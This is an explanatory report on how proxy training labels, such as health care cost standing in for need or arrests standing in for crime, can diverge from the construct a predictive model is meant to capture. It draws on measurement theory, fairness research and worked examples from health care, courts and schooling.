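# Choosing a training label: the gap between what a model should predict and what the data record

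## What a training label stands for

Supervised prediction uses records of past cases to make guesses about new ones. Each past case has features, written X, which are the facts known before the outcome, and a label, written Y, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For a school pupil, the features might be attendance, earlier marks and year group, and the label might be the pupil's result on the end-of-year test. A learning algorithm searches the past cases for a rule that predicts Y from X with as little error as possible. Given a new pupil's features, the rule returns a number called the score, here a predicted test result.

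A score has no effect until someone uses it to make a decision. A school district with two hundred places in a summer tutoring programme might rank its pupils by predicted result and offer places to the lowest two hundred. Here the decision to offer a place depends only on whether a pupil's score falls below a threshold. In other settings a person decides after seeing the score, as when a judge looks at a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial.

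Systems like this are common. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list uses in criminal justice, health care, education, hiring, lending and social services, and report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools before trial. They also note that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or job prospects, even when the models predict their training data well. One possible reason is that people don't act on the predictions; in one trial they describe, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Another is that the model accurately predicts something other than what it should predict.

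### Construct, label and measurement model

The tutoring programme is for pupils who haven't learned enough, but the district has no record of learning itself, only test results. A pupil's result depends on what she has learned, and also on how well she reads the language of the questions, how much coaching her family paid for, and whether she slept the night before.

Psychologists call the thing of interest, here learning, a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the construct, which is missing from the data, and Y for the label that stands in for it.

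A measurement model is an explicit account of how the construct and other influences together produce the label. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, begin with about the simplest one there is, for a person's height:

reading from the ruler = true height + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. A measurement model for the school test would need more terms: learning, reading ability, coaching, and luck on the day. A district that treats test results as learning itself also has a measurement model, Y = Y*, though it hasn't written it down. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that when income stands in for socioeconomic status, setting the two equal is an assumption that people should state and test before using the numbers.

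Construct validity is the extent to which a label, or a score trained on it, captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and has to be supported by an argument. It also depends on which construct the user has in mind. Test results may be a fair record of what pupils have learned, but many US school districts also use changes in those results to measure how effective each teacher is. One widely used system, as Jacobs and Wallach describe it, treats a pupil's result as the state or district average plus the effects of the pupil's current and past teachers and some noise, with nothing else about the pupil's life included. They retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York middle-school teacher with over 26 years' experience, who got 6 out of 100 from a model of this kind one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much.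 However well the tests recorded learning, school officials were using them to measure teaching, which test results reflect much less directly.

Similar substitutions occur outside schools. US health systems choose patients for extra-care programmes by the predicted cost of their care, though the programmes exist for the patients with the greatest health needs. Courts consult risk scores whose makers count a new arrest as reoffending, though judges want to know whether the defendant will commit a new crime. Online platforms rank posts and videos by predicted clicks, though they hope to show material that users will value.

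People use these labels because they are related to what the model should predict. Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, and people click on things they like. But cost also depends on access to doctors, arrests depend on where the police patrol, and clicks depend on how tempting the headline is. These other influences differ between groups of people, and those differences cause much of the harm.

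### Where the idea came from

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what evidence a psychological test should have before publication. The familiar method was to pick a criterion, an independent outcome such as job performance, and correlate test scores with it. Cronbach and Meehl saw that for many qualities no available criterion is good enough. For example, a researcher who thinks of hunger as a bodily need won't accept "hours since the last feeding" as equivalent to hunger, because one animal may have burned far more energy than another in the same time.

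The criterion used to check a test is not always better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to trust that rating over the test. Training labels can be unreliable in the same way, even though machine learning usually calls the answers against which a model is marked "ground truth".

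Another of their examples applies almost directly to predictive models. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to support a claim about prediction. It isn't enough to support a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Finding out requires other evidence, such as whether scores also track friends' ratings of how tense a person is, or whether palms sweat just as much under a threat unrelated to exams. Similarly, an accuracy figure is enough to support the claim that a model predicts cost, but it can't settle whether the model finds the patients who need care, which is a claim about a construct.

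*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases of a related problem in pay and promotion, where organisations reward one thing and hope for another. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were paid too little complained loudly, but those who were paid too much tended to keep quiet, so new staff soon picked up the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The first cause Kerr gives for such follies is a fascination with "objective" criteria, by which he means managers' liking for simple standards that they can count.

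Kerr's folly differs somewhat from the label problem, though, because it depends on people responding to a reward. In another of his examples, students pursue grades rather than knowledge because grades get them into graduate school. A model trained on the insurer's complaint letters would go wrong even if no clerk ever changed his behaviour, because most of the overpayments would be missing from the record. Clicks can have both problems, since headline writers can see what gets clicked.

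Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, carried the concern into machine learning and US employment law. Their testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), explains that an employer who wants software to find "good" candidates first has to define "good" as a specific, measurable property. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, and each choice may weigh more or less heavily on groups that the law protects. An employer who is careless in specifying the problem can be liable for a disparate impact, meaning a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without a sufficient business reason, even when nobody intended to discriminate. Psychologists' vocabulary had begun to enter machine learning by July 2016, when a set of slides, *Fairness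 in Machine Learning*, listed construct validity as an issue in defining the "target variable", another name for the label.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that turning a business goal into a prediction problem involves negotiation, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. They also explained why a poor label is hard to spot from inside a project. Teams usually test a model on held-back cases whose labels came from the same process as the training labels, so the performance figures measure how well it predicts the label, not the true outcome. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a later study based on interviews with data scientists, suggests that practitioners balance validity with simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements when they choose a target.

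Also in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that used health care cost as a proxy for health need, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. Their study became the best-known example of the label problem. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021), whose title is adapted from Kerr's, argues that training on mismeasured proxies is a mechanism of racial bias distinct from others in the literature and harder to detect.

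Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas together in a 2021 conference paper. They proposed that computer scientists adopt the whole of measurement modelling from the social sciences, including its tests of validity. They also argued that many of the harms discussed in the algorithmic fairness literature come directly from mismatches between a construct and its measured version. Their worked examples show that such mismatches can do serious damage, but not what share of the harm they account for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models used as judges in evaluations.

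### The names in use

Several fields came to the problem separately and gave it different names. Guerdan and colleagues credit the term "label choice bias" to Obermeyer's study, but they prefer "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for the statistical biases that affect proxy labels. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* uses "label (outcome) bias". Statisticians call the problem "outcome measurement error", and "target-construct mismatch" is close to the language of Jacobs and Wallach. The names overlap but don't all mean the same thing, as the tutoring programme can illustrate.

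| Name | What it covers | In the tutoring programme |
|---|---|---|
| Label choice bias | Systematic error in decisions that arises because the label departs from the construct in a patterned way, often differently for different groups | Coaching lifts some pupils' test results above what they have learned, and the programme passes them over |
| Label bias, or label (outcome) bias | Bias in the recorded outcomes, from their definition or from another source | Examiners mark one group's essays more harshly |
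| Target variable bias | Measurement error, plus complications that earlier decisions cause in the labels | Last year's tutoring raised some pupils' results, so similar pupils now look as if they need no help |
| Outcome measurement error | The gap between Y and Y*, whether random or systematic | A result is a few points too high or too low |
| Target-construct mismatch | The gap between the chosen label and the goal, with no particular statistical model in mind | The test covers arithmetic, and the district also cares about reasoning |
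| Omitted payoffs bias | Considerations that matter to the decision-maker and that the predicted outcome leaves out | The district also wants to place siblings together |

The name given to this problem affects where people look for a remedy. A hospital's billing office may record cost to the cent, and the error arises only when someone treats cost as a measure of need. Calling this "measurement error" suggests that the recording was sloppy. "Label choice bias" has the advantage of pointing to a decision that an identifiable person made and could have made differently.

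### Unrepresentative samples and random mistakes

It's tempting to file all this under "bad data", together with two faults that call for different repairs.

An unrepresentative sample contains too few cases of some kind. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst distinguish this from prejudice in the examples themselves. An employer may have corrupted the labels by marking down good disabled workers. It may also have skewed the sample by hiring so few older people that the records contain few examples of successful older employees. If the tutoring district has records only from its suburban schools, adding the city schools will help. If the data already include every pupil in the district and the test rewards coaching, more records will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

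Selective labels fall between a sampling problem and a labeling problem. The data include outcomes only for cases where someone earlier made a certain decision, as when a hospital has a diagnosis only for patients whose doctor ordered a test. The data are incomplete, as in a sampling problem, but the missing part is the labels, and it is missing because of past decisions. Guerdan and colleagues classify this as target variable bias.

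Random mistakes in a label can distort a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks pupils. Suppose the label is pass or fail and clerks enter one result in ten wrongly, regardless of who the pupil is. A pupil with an 80% chance of passing will then be recorded as a pass 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9, plus 0.2 × 0.1), and a pupil with a 20% chance will be recorded as a pass 26% of the time. The model learns probabilities that are too close to 50%, but the order of the pupils stays the same. With enough data, a programme with two hundred places would still reach the same two hundred pupils. A second clerk could also catch the mistakes by checking the forms.

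All of this assumes that the errors affect everyone alike. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging over thousands of profiles won't remove this error, because it runs in the same direction each time and its size varies with gender. Health care cost, used as a label for need, has the same defect when one group of patients finds it harder to see a doctor than another, even though a second check of the bills would find no mistakes.

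## Why accurate prediction of a label can miss the goal

A model trained on hospital bills picks up whatever made the bills large or small. This follows from what training does. An algorithm that predicts a number usually looks for the rule with the smallest average squared error on the label. Take everyone who shares the features x, and suppose that the rule gives them all the prediction c. Their average squared error is

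E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

E[Y | X = x] is the average label among people with features x, and Var(Y | X = x) measures how widely their labels spread around that average. The choice of c doesn't affect the spread. The second term is zero when c equals the average, so with enough data and a flexible enough rule, the score approaches E[Y | X]. Models that predict a yes or no usually approach the same quantity, because the average of a label coded 1 for yes and 0 for no is the probability of a yes.

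Suppose now that the label mixes the construct with some other influence, W:

Y = aY* + bW + noise

W could be access to care, for instance, or the number of police nearby, or a post's position on the screen. If the noise averages zero whatever the features, then

E[Y | X] = a E[Y* | X] + b E[W | X]

The model learns both terms because both help to predict Y. It might give a large weight to a patient's distance from the nearest clinic, even if distance has nothing to do with how ill she is, because people who live far away run up smaller bills. The training data don't separate the part of a bill that reflects illness from the part that reflects access, so a more powerful algorithm will only track the access term more closely.

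### A perfect model of spending

Imagine a health system with two groups of patients, A and B, and an extra-care programme that takes anyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000 a year. A patient's need is the number of chronic illnesses they have. The system spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, who find it harder to get appointments.

A full model, which has both the illness count and the group, can predict spending without error. When its predictions are used to decide admission, patients from A get in once they have four illnesses, but patients from B need six, because a patient from B with five still costs only $7,500.

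A model could instead use only the illness count, without the group. If A and B are equal in size and have the same mix of illness counts, its best prediction is the average of the two groups, $1,750 per illness, and it admits everyone at five illnesses.

| Illnesses | Spending in group A | Spending in group B | Prediction from the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $8,750 |
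| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $10,500 |

The count-only model is worse at predicting spending. Among patients with five illnesses, its prediction is $1,250 too low for every patient in A and $1,250 too high for every patient in B. But it gives equally ill patients the same prediction, which the full model doesn't. Anyone who chose between them on accuracy would choose the full model.

The count-only model favours neither A nor B here only because the example assumes the illness counts are right. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both outcomes and features imperfectly. If patients in B see doctors less often, doctors will have diagnosed fewer of their illnesses, and a model that uses only diagnoses would also favour A.

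### Calibrated for one thing, miscalibrated for another

Developers often check whether a score is calibrated for an outcome, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The full model is calibrated for spending, since everyone with a score of $12,000 costs $12,000. But those patients have six illnesses in group A and eight in group B.

The same thing happens with imperfect models. Let k be the average spending per unit of need in a group, and suppose that within a group, among people with the same need, the score carries no further information about spending. If the score is calibrated for spending, then at any score s

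k_A × E[Y* | s, A] = s = k_B × E[Y* | s, B]

so the average need at that score is s/k_A in group A and s/k_B in group B. These differ whenever k_A and k_B differ. The relationship between spending and need doesn't have to be a straight line for the trouble to arise. If B costs less than A at every level of need, the two groups can't have the same distribution of need at the same score, because B would then cost less on average and the score would no longer be calibrated for spending.

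When the label differs from the goal, good calibration on the label is no reassurance, and can even be a clue to what went wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited a cost-based algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Slides by Mullainathan (2021) show that its scores were well calibrated by race for total use of health care. But Black patients used less care than white patients at every level of health, so scores that accurately predicted use were biased as predictions of health.

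### Why more data doesn't help

With a finite number of records, a score's distance from the goal has two parts:

score − E[Y* | X] = (score − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − E[Y* | X])

More records shrink the first part, because the model gets a better estimate of the average label, but they don't change the second part. If the label equals the construct plus random error unrelated to the features, the second part is the same for everyone, and the order of the scores is right. If the error follows a pattern, as it does when one group has worse access to care, the second part varies from person to person, and adding more hospital bills to the data doesn't remove it.

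A model's accuracy on held-back labels doesn't show whether the label matches the goal. Suppose a hospital programme admits patients by predicted spending, and the hospital's records contain spending but no illness counts. Patients in group A cost $8,000 on average and patients in group B cost $6,000. Both groups might average four illnesses, with B getting less care for each one. Alternatively, B could average three illnesses and get the same care for each one as A. The records and accuracy figures would be identical in both cases, but only the first would lead the programme to pass over people as ill as those it admits.

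Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define a label as biased when the probability that it matches the construct differs between groups, and they note that nobody can establish this from the data alone. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases most worth paying someone to label. Some versions also aim for fairness by trying to reduce gaps in the model's performance between groups. In simulations and on real data, they found that collecting more labels could make bias worse, and that gaps in measured performance could point to the wrong group as disadvantaged. In the invented example, the full model has no errors in either group, so this kind of check would find no disadvantaged group.

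Some statistical methods can recover predictions of the construct from a faulty label. But Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) explain that the methods they build on require knowledge of how the label errs, and that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the label.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Adding the group to the invented model improved its predictions of spending but made its admissions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) analyzes when this happens in general. The title refers to the common advice to give a model every available feature, on the grounds that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm.

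They compare a simple model, which predicts the label from features X, with a complex model that also has extra features Z. Each makes the best possible prediction of the label from what it has, so the scores are E[Y | X] and E[Y | X, Z]. In this report's notation, the complex model's average squared error on the construct, minus the simple model's, is

(E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(E[Y | X, Z], Y* | X)]

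The part in brackets is the complex model's improvement in predicting the label. It is never negative, and here it counts against the complex model. The covariance in the last term is positive if, among people with the same X, those whom the complex model scores higher also tend to have more of the construct. If that term is zero or negative on average, the complex model predicts the construct less accurately whenever Z changes the scores.

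In the proof, let M be the amount by which adding Z changes a person's score. Among people with the same X, these changes average out to zero. Expanding the squared errors shows that the complex model's extra error is the average of M² minus twice the average of M × Y*. The first term is the error added by changing the scores, and the second offsets it only if the changes tend to move scores towards the true value, Y*. When the label is the construct, the second term is twice the first, so extra features can't increase the error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this also holds when the label equals the construct plus noise that is independent of the features.

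The spending example fits the formula. At the average rate of $1,750 per illness, a patient with four illnesses has a need of $7,000, which the count-only model predicts exactly. Adding the group moves the prediction for every patient with four illnesses up or down by $1,000, for a squared error of 1,000,000. The covariance is zero because equally ill patients have the same need.

An easier rule applies when the complex model adds a single feature, Z, that enters linearly. If, among people who are alike on X, Z correlates with the label in one direction and with the construct in the other, or doesn't correlate with the construct at all, leaving Z out gives better predictions of the construct. This condition is sufficient but not necessary because, by the same formula, a feature that correlates with both in the same direction still does harm if a unit of it moves the score by more than twice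 as much as it moves the construct.

The rule is hard to use because the records show only how a feature correlates with the label. Its correlation with the construct has to be assumed, unless someone has measured the construct in at least some cases.

#### Arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first illustrate the theorem with a made-up population. Each person has a level of criminal behaviour in each of two periods and lives in a neighbourhood with some level of policing. Arrests in each period depend on behaviour and policing. The simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and the complex model also uses the neighbourhood.

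Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record where there are more police. He is then less likely than the other person to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model that takes neighbourhood into account will correctly give him a higher score for arrest, but his score should be lower if the goal is to predict crime.

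Each relationship in the illustration has an adjustable strength. When policing's effect on arrest, behaviour's effect on arrest and the link between behaviour in the two periods are all set to 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, neighbourhood has a covariance of about +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour among people with the same record. Because the signs are opposite, the simple model, which omits neighbourhood, predicts crime better. It continues to do so until neighbourhood's effect on behaviour reaches about 0.38, where neighbourhood explains about 14% of the variation in behaviour. Leaving out a feature can therefore be right even when it is moderately related to the construct.

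Their next analysis uses 25,918 real cases of people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model predicts rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the complex model adds whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who went on to commit a crime, they simulated it, giving each person a probability of reoffending whose log-odds were

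−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Here Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and crime. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is about 43% in a lightly policed district. If ρ is −0.5, it is about 31% in a heavily policed one.

They judged the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The simple model predicted simulated crime better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was positive enough. Whether to include location therefore depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from arrest data. The result doesn't show which model better predicts real crime. The simulation also assumes that age and past arrests relate to crime much as they relate to arrest, because their weights come from approximating a regression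 on future arrests.

#### Patients with high needs

Health data offered a more direct test, because they include measures of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team released, which approximates the statistical patterns of the original patient records. Both of their models predict future medical costs. The complex model uses 150 predictors, covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the simple model uses only the 128 that describe current health.

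They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and also enrolled more Black patients. So dropping 22 predictors made a model trained on cost better at finding ill patients, with the label unchanged.

This is stronger evidence than the arrest simulation, but the simple model left out both past spending and demographics, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The count of chronic diseases also includes only what doctors found. If doctors miss more illness in one group than in another, the simple model's real advantage could be larger or smaller than it appears.

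#### Choosing what to leave out

Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the theorem doesn't provide a method for choosing which features to drop. They tried one approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. Islev and colleagues treated these scores as the truth, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by an average of up to 2.5 points each way.

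One of their models used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the applicants' documents. Another used 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. A third used both. The two models with embeddings predicted the biased label better than the model with only the 396 items, but that model predicted the true scores best. Although the researchers had left out gender, it could be predicted from the embeddings almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.6%), so a model could reproduce the points added to men's scores. When the bias was largest, the embeddings-only model put almost no women in its top fifth.

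The result depends partly on the study's design. Islev and colleagues developed the items with the admissions staff, whose scores served as the truth, so the items probably covered nearly everything that mattered to those scores. Few developers will have such a complete list. Leaving out relevant information can also bias a model's predictions. Even with no bias in the label, the embeddings-only model scored applications 0.67 points lower on average when the researchers altered them to read as a man's. Perhaps the embeddings captured some relevant facts poorly and the model used gender as a proxy for them. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added the 396 items.

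### Correct records of the wrong situation

The theorem assumes that there is a true outcome, which a better record might contain. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that in medicine there is often no such outcome, because doctors want to know what would happen in circumstances that never occur.

In 1995, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another algorithm, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors explained that this was probably because they often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used a model with this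 rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that made them appear low-risk.

Doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, but the records showed what happened under the care patients actually received. Tal calls this kind of mismatch target specification bias. It can remain after developers have corrected every recording error and faulty diagnosis, and in this case there was no reason to think anyone had miscounted the deaths. It also differs from using cost to stand for illness, because death was the right kind of outcome to record. A better label therefore can't remove it completely. More records from the same hospital wouldn't have exposed it either, since the doctors would have gone on giving asthmatics extra care.

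Tal proposes a remedy from metrology, the science of measurement. The official second is defined by a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory can produce. More than a dozen reference clocks approximate it, each slightly off. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition, and they carry the remaining uncertainty over to any clock they calibrate against it. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy similarly, relative to the target as doctors define it and with a margin for the remaining uncertainty. This would be more honest than reporting accuracy alone, but hospitals are much less able than physicists to estimate the error. Physicists can vary the density of the caesium atoms and use theory to predict how the clock would run at zero density, but a hospital can't withhold care from asthmatics to learn how they would fare without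 it. Tal also acknowledges that machine learning's methods for reporting this kind of information are at an early stage.

Whether Caruana's label was wrong depends on who was going to use the prediction, and for what. Tal argues that a model can reproduce reliable labels on new patients and still be inaccurate. To call it accurate because machine learning is only meant to find associations that hold in the real world, Tal says, confuses the label with the thing it stands for. That seems right for a doctor choosing a treatment. It's less convincing for a manager who wants to know how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need next week, because that depends on the care patients will actually get.

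### When the gap is harmless

If nearly every target is imperfectly specified, a gap alone can't be enough to reject a label. Tal accepts that some gaps are negligible in practice. A kitchen scale is many steps removed from the physical constants that define the kilogram, but it works because the relationships between those steps are stable and well enough known.

For a programme with a fixed number of places, the label does no harm if it puts people in the right order. Suppose the invented health system spent $1,750 per illness on everyone. Ranking patients by expected spending would then give the same order as ranking them by expected illness, so the programme would take the same people. This requires the relationship between spending and illness to be the same in both groups.

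A label can favour some patients over others who are equally ill, even when its average error is the same in every group. If half the patients in each group have a condition treated with expensive drugs, and the other half have an equally serious condition treated with cheap ones, average spending per illness is the same in A as in B. Comparing the groups would therefore reveal no problem, but a programme that selects patients by predicted spending would still fill its places with those whose drugs are expensive.

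Ranking people correctly isn't always enough, either. If a court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the label overstates every defendant's risk by five percentage points, the ranking is still perfect, but the court detains people whose real risk is 16%.

A gap can also be harmless because of where the threshold happens to fall. Suppose the health system spent $2,000 per illness in A and $1,800 in B, and set the threshold for admission at $7,000. Patients in both groups would need four illnesses to get in. If a budget cut then raised the threshold to $8,000, patients in A would still need four, but patients in B would need five.

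## Turning a goal into candidate labels

A gap between label and construct may or may not do harm, depending on how people use the score, so choosing a label starts with the decision the score will inform. Before training a model, the team should write down four things, shown here for the tutoring programme.

1. The decision. "Which pupils will we offer one of two hundred summer places?" is a decision. "Understand which pupils are at risk" isn't, because nothing in particular follows from the answer.
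2. Whom the programme should reach, and why. The district may want the pupils who have learned least, because it owes every child a basic education. Or it may want the pupils who would learn most from a summer of tutoring, because places are scarce.
3. The construct, in ordinary words. This could be "how far a pupil is from being able to follow next year's lessons". Nobody should have opened the data yet.
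4. Several labels that could stand in for it, such as the end-of-year test result, the teacher's rating of whether the pupil is ready to move up, or marks in the first term of the following year.

A team that looks at the data first tends to describe its goal in terms of the columns it finds. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health care organisations and their regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) ask teams to state the goal "before we ever touch the data". They call the construct a model should predict the "ideal target" and the label it is trained on the "actual target".

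Their main example shows that both can be hard to find out. The leader of a population health team calls an algorithm a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, answers that it predicts risk. According to the developer's promotional material, the algorithm predicts a patient's total medical spending over the next year. A further conversation about how the team uses the scores reveals that the top few per cent of patients go straight into a programme of extra help. Only then can anyone write down the ideal target, which Obermeyer and colleagues put as "health care needs, for which extra help and attention can make a difference".

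### The Playbook's steps and its table of targets

The Playbook is mainly for organisations that already use algorithms, so its first step is to list every algorithm the organisation uses or is developing and put a senior person in charge of the list. The second is to screen each algorithm by comparing its ideal target with its actual target, on paper and then in data. The third is to retrain any biased algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target, or stop using it if no repair works. The fourth is to set up regular audits, documentation and a way for staff to report concerns. A team building a new model can go directly to the comparison on paper, for which Obermeyer and colleagues give these examples.

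| Use of the algorithm | Ideal target | Actual target | Reason to suspect bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs; benefit from the programme | Total cost of care | Health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | A condition needing immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency, and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases |
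| Deciding where patients go after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical measures of mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility has a larger impact on people who lack income |
| Scheduling clinic appointments | Voluntarily missing an appointment | Missing an earlier appointment for any reason | Some groups face more barriers to getting there |
| Targeting preventive care | New onset of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance transaction | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
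| Grading knee x-rays | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on the x-ray | Radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups |

Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high in all six cases. These ratings are hypotheses that help an organisation decide which algorithms to examine first. Because the researchers picked the examples, the ratings don't show how common the problem is. They report, without giving a count, that in their work with dozens of organisations, algorithms aimed at the wrong target were far more common than algorithms that aimed at the right target but missed it.

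The gap in the appointments row is the easiest to overlook because the label sounds so similar to the goal. A patient who couldn't find transport and one who decided not to come get the same entry in the clinic's records. The difference becomes visible only once someone writes "voluntarily" in the second column.

People who know the work can often suggest better candidate labels than people who know the database. At a large academic medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the urgent conditions they wouldn't want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes that the hospital's records contained. This gave the team several measures of urgency, which they could use to check the existing triage algorithm.

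The triage example also shows why the decision has to come first. An initial assessment takes little time, and the medical team can always move on to someone else, so overlooking a critically ill patient is much worse than assessing a patient who turns out to be fine. In the extra-care programme, by contrast, giving a place to someone who doesn't need it takes that place from another patient.

### Need and benefit

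The first row of the table gives two ideal targets, need and benefit, which can pick out different people. Suppose one pupil would get 30 marks in next year's test without tutoring and 32 with it, and another would get 50 without it and 60 with it. The first pupil has the greater need, but the second would gain five times as much. A district that offers tutoring places to the pupils with the lowest predicted results will choose the first pupil.

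Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome that a person would have without the programme and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Need, which they often call baseline risk, depends only on Y(0). Benefit is the treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0). It can't be a column in anyone's data, because each pupil either gets the tutoring or doesn't. What researchers can estimate is the average effect among people with the same features:

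τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A trustworthy estimate of a programme's effect usually requires a randomised trial. Without one, researchers need data on everything that influenced both who got the programme and how they fared afterwards. Predicting Y(0), the outcome without the programme, is far easier because records from before the programme began are enough. This is one reason so many programmes select people by need. Another is a belief that the worst-off people have the most to gain.

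Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested that belief using five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, a job training programme, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of them the estimated benefit rose with baseline risk, but in the job training trial it was flat. The estimates were so uncertain that they gave very little statistically significant evidence that high-risk people gained more. Selecting people by risk tended to do better than selecting them at random, though the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial.

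Selecting by predicted benefit did significantly better than selecting by risk in only one of the five trials, the one on class size. In most of the others, there was too little data or the features were too uninformative for a model to learn who would benefit. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by giving it information about each person's outcome. This model beat selection by risk in all five trials, and usually did at least as well even after they deliberately biased the data. No real programme has such information, so the simulation probably overstates what better modelling could achieve. Still, for an organisation that only wants the largest total gain, selecting by need looks like a fallback, used because benefit is hard to predict.

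Some organisations want more than the largest total gain. The district might value a mark more highly when it goes to a pupil who is far behind. In the tutoring example, it would prefer the first pupil only if it valued that pupil's marks more than five times as highly as the second's. Sharma and Wilder did a similar calculation for the trials. Where selecting by benefit was better before any weighting, selecting by risk usually became better only if the policymaker gave people at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of people at the 25th. They add that someone who thinks the most vulnerable have a claim to help regardless of how much they gain may do better to target vulnerability directly.

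A team can also word the construct to combine the two. "Needs for which extra help can make a difference" excludes illness that the programme can't affect, and the team could rank the remaining patients by severity. Avoidable cost, one of the Playbook's candidate labels, partly does this by leaving out spending that better care couldn't have prevented.

### Why teams settle for convenient labels

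Few teams work in this order. The fifteen data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in health care, generally started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. Several had a firm minimum for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to pursue a project. They were more flexible about validity, probably because no single number summarizes it.

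Some of the data scientists' reasons for compromise were good. One at an online maths tutoring company didn't want to test pupils more often just to get better labels, because each test takes time from an already crowded school calendar. Other reasons are easier to question. One data scientist suggested predicting whether university applicants would achieve a grade average above 3.0 because other teams had used that label for admissions. Reusing a label makes results comparable with earlier work, but it also repeats any mistake in the earlier choice.

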